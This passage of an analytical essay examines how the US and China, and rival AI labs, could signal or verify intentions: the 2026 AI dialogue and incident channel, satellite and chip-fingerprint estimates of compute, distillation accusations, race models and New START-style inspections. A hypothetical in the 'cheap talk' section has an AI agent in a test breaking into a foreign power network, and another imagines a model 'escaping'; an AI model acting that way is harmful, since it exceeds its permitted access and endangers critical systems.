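His main case is the end of the Cold War. In 1985, Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. American officials dismissed it as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could start again at any time. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, and that whole tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe. This was much harder to dismiss, because a Soviet government that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. The following year he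 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

Even then, some in Washington suspected that Gorbachev only wanted time to repair the Soviet economy. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the tanks, even a hostile government would have lost little by giving them up. An observer has to guess how much the other side gave up, and what the signal conveys depends on that guess.

The same doubt would apply to a pause in AI training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes that might conclude that China had paused because it was short of chips.

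### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official wordings, which are nearly identical. Each is three sentences long and gives the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

The United States and China differ over what to call the subject of their dialogue. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government's announcement uses "AI" throughout.

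Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade talks. A briefing on those talks by China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), lists the dialogue seventh of ten results, between financial services and an extension of the tariff truce. The ministry says the first session took place during the September talks and the next was due by the end of November.

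Neither announcement defines an incident. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States had proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The White House did not repeat that criterion when it announced the channel. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

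Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account in Chinese state media, gave a longer list of unsettled questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides had yet to decide what counts as a major risk, which events they must report and how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that they had left the specifics for November.

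Neither government promised to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The understanding they reached there on military AI is known mainly from Bessent's television interview the next day, and Reuters quotes no agreed text. Bessent said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI and, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

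Taken literally, the first promise would rule out shipboard guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically, which navies have used for decades. The second would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave software to choose every target. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than that, but how much more depends on which version the two leaders had in mind.

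It is doubtful whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), the official Chinese summary of a call between He and Bessent a few days earlier, covers trade and does not mention AI. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session for November. The two governments may have counted their talks in Shenzhen as the session, but neither seems to have announced one.

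An exploitative government could have agreed to all of this. A government gives up almost nothing by setting up a channel, and it can attend a dialogue without changing its plans. The Shenzhen understanding requires slightly more, since a military that kept humans in its decisions might one day lose to a faster one that did not. But that risk lies in the future, and only a state that keeps its word would face it. Outsiders are also least likely to catch a breach when it involves the AI in a weapon.

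A more substantive promise would reveal more about a government's intentions. The Caixin article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A government that agreed to such requirements would have to impose them on its own companies, which would bear some cost. Its rival could at least see whether the government had passed the rules.

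### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments also discuss military AI in wider talks. Since 2014, they have held UN expert meetings in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. They have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding.

Agreeing to negotiate does little to show good intentions, since a state that wants no rules can join the talks and obstruct them. The positions that states take in the talks may be more informative. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. Like refusing inspection, this is weak evidence of bad intentions, because a state that meant to comply but expected its rivals to cheat would resist a treaty just as a state that wanted to act without limits would.

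### What cheap talk can still do

Cheap talk can still be informative when both parties want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take, so each can believe the other's signal.

Suppose a test goes wrong and an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the American government. If Washington sends a message within the hour, naming the company and the internet addresses the agent is using, Chinese engineers can compare it with their own logs and block the intrusion. Washington wants Beijing to know the truth in this case, and Beijing can check part of the message itself. The message could prevent a retaliation that neither side wants, though it proves nothing about what else the United States is building.

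Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. Bessent similarly describes the AI dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups created at the September summit could help stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

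If both governments have declared that humans will decide on major operations, an officer who sees an unexpected launch by the other side's drones has some reason to consider a malfunction before assuming that its leaders ordered the launch. This helps only if the officer believes the declaration, and an exploitative state could use that belief to pass off an attack as a malfunction.

Sceptics can point out that a channel works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. The two militaries already had the means to talk, but China declined. Either country could also refuse to answer a call on an AI channel.

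Messages can also mislead. A government might say "our model escaped" after a real accident, or to excuse a deliberate attack that has been discovered. The timing of an alert would help distinguish the two. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim notices it admits a fault and gives up whatever the intrusion might have gained, which an attacker would seldom do. Over time, each government could learn a good deal about the other's intentions from how it uses the channel, though little from the channel's existence.

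Vague wording also risks leaving two governments with less trust in each other than if they had promised nothing. In Hawley's account of trust, a disappointment becomes a betrayal when it breaks a commitment. If Beijing understood the Shenzhen promise to cover major operations and Washington understood it to cover every military decision, an ordinary Chinese exercise could look to Washington like a broken promise.

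American policy so far suggests little new trust. Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This seems about right. The channel demands little of either government and might one day prevent a disaster, so it is worth setting up, but it gives neither government grounds to change its mind about the other.

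### Offers to slow down

Companies make similar promises to each other. A laboratory may say that it would slow down if its rivals did, but it gives up nothing by making this offer unless they accept.

Suppose that an exploitative laboratory would lose 8 by slowing down, as in the earlier example, and gain 1 by looking responsible. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rivals will accept its offer to slow down, its expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the gain, so it makes the offer. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 4, and it doesn't make the offer. The offer is therefore evidence of good intentions only when acceptance is a real possibility. With several laboratories in at least two countries, each can usually count on at least one rival refusing. Laboratories can also use competition law as an excuse for not slowing down, because competitors who agree to hold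 back their products may be breaking it.

Who makes an offer also affects what others can infer from it. A laboratory that has fallen behind would gain from a pause that let it catch up, while the leader would gain from a freeze that kept everyone in place, so either might propose the version that suits it for reasons unrelated to safety.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested that the promise might typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough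 and close enough, so an exploitative company could have made the same promise and then never found a rival that qualified.

A laboratory could make its offer more convincing by setting the condition for it in advance and letting an outsider decide when rivals had met it. It could also go first, for instance by holding back a finished model for two months and losing customers to competitors that kept selling theirs. Rivals might still wonder whether the laboratory was using the model internally to speed up its own research, which would make the delay a much smaller sacrifice than it appeared.

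According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The tools are meant to let the United States and China pace development without trusting each other naively, for example by proving that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in governments paying for them.

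Judging by that description, the signatories gave up very little. The request asked the government to support research, but it did not commit any company to slow down, use the tools once they existed, or open its data centres to tests. A developer that meant to race as fast as it could might have signed to look responsible, expecting the tools to take years. The signatories did take on a small risk. If Congress later proposes a pacing rule, they will find it harder to argue that pacing is a bad idea, and the rule's supporters can cite the signature of any signatory that lobbies against it.

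The signatories could have given stronger evidence of their intentions by offering some of their own chips for trials of the tools, or by saying which limits they would accept if the trials succeeded. But their request can be worth granting even if it is weak evidence of what they intend. At present, a laboratory that promised to slow down and then carried on in secret would have a fair chance of going undetected. Working tools would reduce that chance, which would give a laboratory that planned to cheat more reason not to promise.

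## Observing a rival without its consent

Rivals can already watch each other without consent. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing so by satellite in the early 1960s. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification or deliberately hide things from them. The phrase covers satellites, sensors and other tools a state uses to watch a rival without the rival's cooperation.

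Governments are no longer the only observers. Companies now sell satellite images sharp enough to count the cooling fans on a roof, and small private groups have produced much of the public evidence on Chinese computing.

### What shows from outside

Satellite images are best at showing construction, and therefore capability. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The frame was still only nearing completion in August, although the developer may have meant something else by "steel structures".

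Aerial and satellite images reveal only conduct that happens outdoors. The AI company xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. A rival state could have bought a satellite image of the site, though it could not have flown an aeroplane over it.

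A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its capacity, and moving fans show that it is running. But heat does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Customs data show declared shipments of chips and equipment, but not smuggled goods or where a chip goes after it leaves the port. Procurement records and building permits give earlier signs of what a rival is planning. A tender may state what a ministry wants a computer for, which is some evidence of intention, but plans change and a buyer doing sensitive work can omit the purpose.

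When a developer publishes a model, anyone can test what it can do. The developer may have a better one in reserve.

| Evidence | Capability | Conduct | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size and progress of a site | Outdoor activity | Little |
| Heat and power use | Rough computing capacity | Whether a site is running | Little |
| Customs data | Declared imports | What crossed the border | Little |
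| Procurement records and permits | Planned capacity | What a buyer ordered | Some, if they state a purpose |
| Published models | What the released model can do | Traces of how the developer made it | Little |
| Insiders | Whatever they had access to | Whatever they saw | Plans and orders they knew of |

Insiders can reveal things that satellite images cannot. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it, and outside experts raised their estimates of Israel's arsenal. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a germ-weapons programme much larger than Western governments had suspected, even though satellites had been passing over its laboratories for years.

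Vanunu spent 18 years in prison, which few people would risk for an invented story. Other insiders gain by exaggerating. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for war in 2003. A government that hears from an insider therefore has to ask what the person stood to gain, as it would with any other signal.

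An AI researcher who discovers a hidden training run may have some legal protection for reporting it to the authorities at home, as in California. Telling a rival government about it would probably be a serious crime in either the United States or China. An agreement could protect people who report breaches to a joint body, but they would have to trust their own government to honour that protection.

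### How Epoch AI measured a Huawei data centre

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the group made this estimate without seeing any chips.

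The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so Epoch AI ruled it out as a site for power-intensive AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment. The analysts worked out each cooling unit's capacity from its type and size, added the capacities, and divided the total by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

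Satellite images suggest that three of the four buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, spinning fans have coloured ghosts because the satellite records different colours a split second apart, and the blades move in between.

| Step | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing in four buildings | 286 megawatts | Number, type and size of cooling units |
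| Allow for empty racks | 216 megawatts | A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole district |
| Leave out the building that is not yet running | 170 megawatts | Fans, vapour, parked cars and a local government notice |
| Chips installed | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B | Estimated Huawei sales, with four months from sale to use |
| Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips | 81,000 | Huawei's disclosures, which make a 910C worth about 0.76 of an H100 |
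| Share of Colossus 2 | About 7% | An estimate that Colossus 2 has 14 times as much capacity |

The occupancy rate comes from *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's data page on the site. It is one of the less reliable figures, because an average for a whole district may not hold for Huawei's newest buildings.

The cooling estimate has a better record. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its estimates of computing power within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the estimate can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the type of cooling. They once calculated an absurdly high 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken its condensers for cooling towers.

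Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If its figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between about 3% and 12% of that site's computing capacity. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

The estimate of the site's computing power depends heavily on the type of chip. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's B200 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s and drawing about 1.74 kilowatts with its share of the surrounding equipment, the site would hold about 98,000 chips. Together they would be worth some 244,000 H100s, or over 20% of Epoch AI's first estimate for Colossus 2. Huawei is unlikely to have filled its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but the images alone could not rule it out.

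The figure also does not measure China as a whole. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a July report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site, with nearly six times Horinger's current power. Z.ai had switched on only part of it, so the site's working capacity could be much lower.

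Some sites may be hard to spot. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a cluster of 100,000 AI processors in a Zhengzhou hall of only about 2,000 square metres. The cluster must still release its heat, so the cooling equipment may reveal more than the building. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, so an official checking the imagined agreement on training runs could not conclude much from finding no undeclared site in the database.

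Estimating computing capacity from demand can catch what the images miss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that running China's chatbots, recommendation systems and other AI services takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously, or about 431,000 if chips are busy 55% of the time. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of around 558,000, though this includes any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

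### Traces of Blackwell chips

Export rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without an American licence, and nobody has reported such a licence. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that four Chinese developers had used the chips anyway. His study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only models that the companies had released publicly.

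Before training a model, a developer fills it with random-looking numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Their layout depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue's group recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced them. A match with 148 cores points to Nvidia's Blackwell B200 or B300, and a match with 152 points to the Blackwell GB200 or GB300.

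Six models matched, two each from DeepSeek and Moonshot and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. Moonshot's two share a seed, so one may be a further-trained version of the other, which would leave five separate cases. Earlier models from all four companies matched Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, as did the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation, and in a search that large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

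Unemployment Labs also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and got every one right. With only 24 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. It could be higher for Blackwell if most of the test cases used other chips.

A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern. The researchers ruled this out for one DeepSeek model and considered it very unlikely for the other five. AMD's chip is also restricted, so a mistake would mainly affect which supplier is identified, rather than the conclusion.

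The larger gap in the evidence is that starting a model on a chip does not prove it was trained there. A developer could in principle generate a model's first numbers on one borrowed Blackwell machine and do the rest elsewhere. That seems an odd way to work, and Unemployment Labs infers that the companies also trained on Blackwell, using roughly 500 to 3,000 chips per model for two to three months. But the traces do not show where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them in another country, and the study does not establish that anyone broke the law.

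This is evidence of past conduct, and it may be hard to collect again. A developer that wants to hide its hardware can now generate the starting numbers on a different chip or keep its model private.

### The distillation accusations

Developers can also watch what rivals do with their products. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month.

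A provider's logs typically show what each account asked, when, and from which internet address, as well as how the customer paid. One customer who asks 50,000 mathematics questions may be running a tutoring service. But if thousands of accounts open in the same week, pay with the same few cards and work through different parts of one list of questions, someone is almost certainly harvesting answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges of this kind, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, based partly on internet addresses and data attached to the requests.

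Coordinated traffic is easier to detect than to attribute to a rival's distillation. American providers do not officially serve mainland China, so resellers there pool accounts for ordinary users, whose traffic can also look coordinated. The provider's logs also don't record whether a customer trained a model on the answers, used them to test one, or resold them. If a Chinese model later repeats an American model's unusual mistakes, that strengthens the case for distillation, but AI-written text is now so common online that a model can pick up such habits without deliberate distillation.

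Outsiders could judge the accusations better if the providers published their logs. But publishing them would expose customers' conversations and help future harvesters avoid detection, so the providers face their own trade-off between transparency and security.

In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. That defense doesn't settle whether the six companies did what the agencies allege. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

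The two sides also differ on how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does grow, it will be difficult to tell which of the two was responsible.

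### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which rivals can behave less carefully when they see each other clearly.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, and at *e* = 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

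When μ is large, differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. The model gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The winner is weak only if both teams are, which becomes rare as μ grows. When each team can see the other, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team with a strong rival close behind therefore cuts corners, although it would have felt safe if it had not known. For two teams with μ of at least *e* + 1, the chances of disaster are

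own capability only: (*e* + 1)² / 3μ²

both capabilities: *e*/μ − *e*²/3μ².

The first falls with the square of μ and the second roughly with μ, so seeing the rival is worse when capability matters a lot. Seeing the rival is better in the second row of the table, where enmity and μ are both lower. Knowing nothing, even about one's own capability, is never worse than either, but a government can hardly avoid knowing how good its own laboratories are.

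The best team always wins this race, which leaves out luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put it back for a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is about 55% when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20. If a small lead barely helps, neither state has much reason to give up safety for it.

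Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting states see each other's strength is more dangerous than letting each know only its own, but only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the example they plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that, seeing each other's strength is safer, because the safety gained when a state finds its rival far behind outweighs the safety lost when it finds the rival close.

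The historical cases fit the model less neatly. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, American officials had learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Under the model, that discovery should have calmed the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, which suggests that better information can arrive too late to stop a programme that has money and supporters.

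Both models also describe a single choice, so neither rival can promise restraint, watch whether the other keeps its promise, and respond if it doesn't. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) criticizes Armstrong's model for leaving out observation and coordination over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In their model, racing and holding back can both be stable, depending on the risk of disaster, the profits and how fast safety improves. Holding back becomes harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them.

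The effect of information about a rival therefore depends on whether the two states have an agreement. Without one, they may race harder when they discover that they are close. If they have agreed to slow down, they need to be able to observe each other, because otherwise each will suspect the other of breaking the agreement.

It also matters which evidence the United States and China look at. An American official who relies on Horinger would see China as far behind and might feel able to spend more time on safety. One who relies on published Chinese models would see China as only months behind, which is the dangerous case in both of the simpler models. To choose between these readings, the official would need to know how far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, which satellites cannot show.

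## Inspection limited to agreed facts

Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. Each of the 400 deployed US land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. A rival has to send inspectors to check the actual number. Governments have worked out ways to let inspectors check a specific fact while hiding nearly everything else.

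### A New START inspection

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The previous treaty, START I, had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START instead counted the warheads mounted on each missile, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a guide written for the US Senate. Inspectors therefore had to see real missiles without learning how the warheads were built.

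Both countries kept a shared database of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a serial number for every missile and a scale diagram of every site open to inspection. If one of them took a missile out of its silo for repairs, it had five days to tell the other.

An American team landed at an agreed Russian airport and, within four hours, named the base it wanted to see. Russia then had one hour to freeze the base, which meant that nobody could remove a missile or a container large enough to hide one, open a silo, or start work on warheads. Russian escorts told the Americans how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the Americans then chose a missile to check. Russia therefore had to state the number for every missile there before it knew which one the team would choose.

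At the silo, the Americans confirmed the location with a satellite receiver and watched from nearby as the crew opened the door. The crew could remove the front of the missile and prepare it out of sight. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspectors first made sure the preparation room held no other warheads, then watched or sealed its exits. The Russians could cover each warhead but had to show the inspectors the covers beforehand. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team could search the room for any warhead the crew had taken off.

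Some of the shapes might be decoys or ballast, which did not count. If the inspectors doubted that an object was one of these, the Russians could use a neutron detector to prove it was non-nuclear, since a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons. They measured the background radiation twice and set the limit at the average plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. An object at or below 140 went into the report as non-nuclear. A higher reading was also reported, and the two governments had to decide what it meant.

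Each visit checked the warheads on only one missile. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and 10 of them carry extra warheads. One visit to a randomly chosen missile has a 20% chance of finding one of the 10, and five such visits have a 67% chance of finding at least one. A country that cheated on a large scale would probably get caught within a few years, but one that hid a few extra warheads might not.

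Under New START, each country could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, such as storage depots and repair plants. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one New START visit could gather information that had once taken two. There were also fewer sites to visit, with 35 in Russia compared with 70 across four former Soviet republics, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Such limits can be hard to agree on, and a dispute over how many inspections to allow helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

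The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. The quota allowed 324 inspections in the treaty's first nine years, so both sides must have used almost all of theirs.

The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. UNITED24 Media's *Russia and US Enter a World With No Nuclear Limits* recounts that Russia refused to let American inspectors return in August 2022, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

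The inspections ended because of a war unrelated to the treaty, not because they had failed or exposed secrets. American estimates then became vaguer. The State Department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it. Counting the warheads on a few missiles would have helped to determine whether it had.

### Managed access

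A treaty can list missile bases in advance, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has to cover ordinary factories, because the same equipment can make pesticides or nerve agents. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The host cannot refuse, but under an arrangement called managed access, it can negotiate limits that shield whatever the inspectors do not need to see.

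The convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. The host can also limit chemical analysis to testing for certain banned substances, so that a company does not reveal the recipe for a legal product. But a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that it is complying. If inspectors want to know what is inside a shrouded tank, for example, the host might offer them a sample from its outlet pipe.

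Under managed access, the host and the inspectors must settle much of what the inspectors may see during the inspection itself. A host can call almost anything sensitive, and an inspector cannot easily tell a trade secret from a violation without seeing it. Rivals have little experience of how such disputes would end, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits, but mostly to sites the host had declared.

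### Instruments that show only yes or no

Inspectors can count warheads that are under covers. But if a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead and not a dummy, which would require measuring what is inside.

Measuring a warhead's radiation can reveal a lot about its design. In 1989, the Soviet Union let independent American scientists record the gamma rays from one of its warheads in the Black Sea. The researchers later published models of a simplified warhead. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the publications that followed probably contain the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built.

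An information barrier is an instrument that measures something secret but shows only yes or no, usually with a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes the two problems it creates. The host has to be sure that the instrument does not leak the measurement, for example through a hidden memory chip. The inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green for anything. The instrument normally stays with the host before an inspection, which gives the host time to tamper with it.

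Solving one of these problems tends to make the other worse. The inspector would feel safest after taking the instrument home and dismantling it, but the host would then be reluctant to let it near a warhead. New START's rules for neutron detectors avoided this conflict by letting each side partly dismantle equipment that the other supplied. Those detectors only counted neutrons, so they could leak very little information. An instrument that recognises a warhead has to record far more, and it normally relies on computer chips whose circuits are too small for anyone to inspect completely.

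One response is to avoid digital chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a test of an information barrier that uses analog circuits. The device times neutrons as they pass through an object. Fast neutrons arrive before slow ones, and each material blocks neutrons of particular speeds, so a count in a narrow time window indicates whether a certain material is there. The two sides agree on the windows beforehand, and the device measures nothing else. It distinguished highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, from a fake made of depleted uranium, which cannot, but the researchers had no plutonium to test.

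The two sides also have to agree on what qualifies an object for a yes result. They can require a few attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly which fakes would pass. Or they can compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This method is much harder to cheat, but it requires a more revealing measurement.

### Checking a warhead without measuring it

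In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare objects with a template without recording any secret information. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The method works roughly like printing a photograph on top of its own negative, which leaves a uniform grey.

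A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that the neutrons it expects will bring the total to an agreed figure, which is 1,000 in this invented example.

| Detector | Count through a genuine warhead | Secret preload | Total for a genuine warhead | Count through a fake | Total for the fake |
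|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,150 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, every total is about 1,000, which the inspector knew in advance, so the totals reveal nothing about the design. The fake has too little material in front of detector C, so that detector's total is 150 too high. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, the square root of 1,000, so this excess is nearly five times the usual variation. The inspector could not distinguish an excess of 30 from random variation without a longer exposure.

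The preloads must vary randomly too. If the host put exactly 550 counts on detector C every time, only the remaining 450 would vary, and an inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out the 450 from the spread of the totals. The host avoids this by making the preloads with a neutron source as well.

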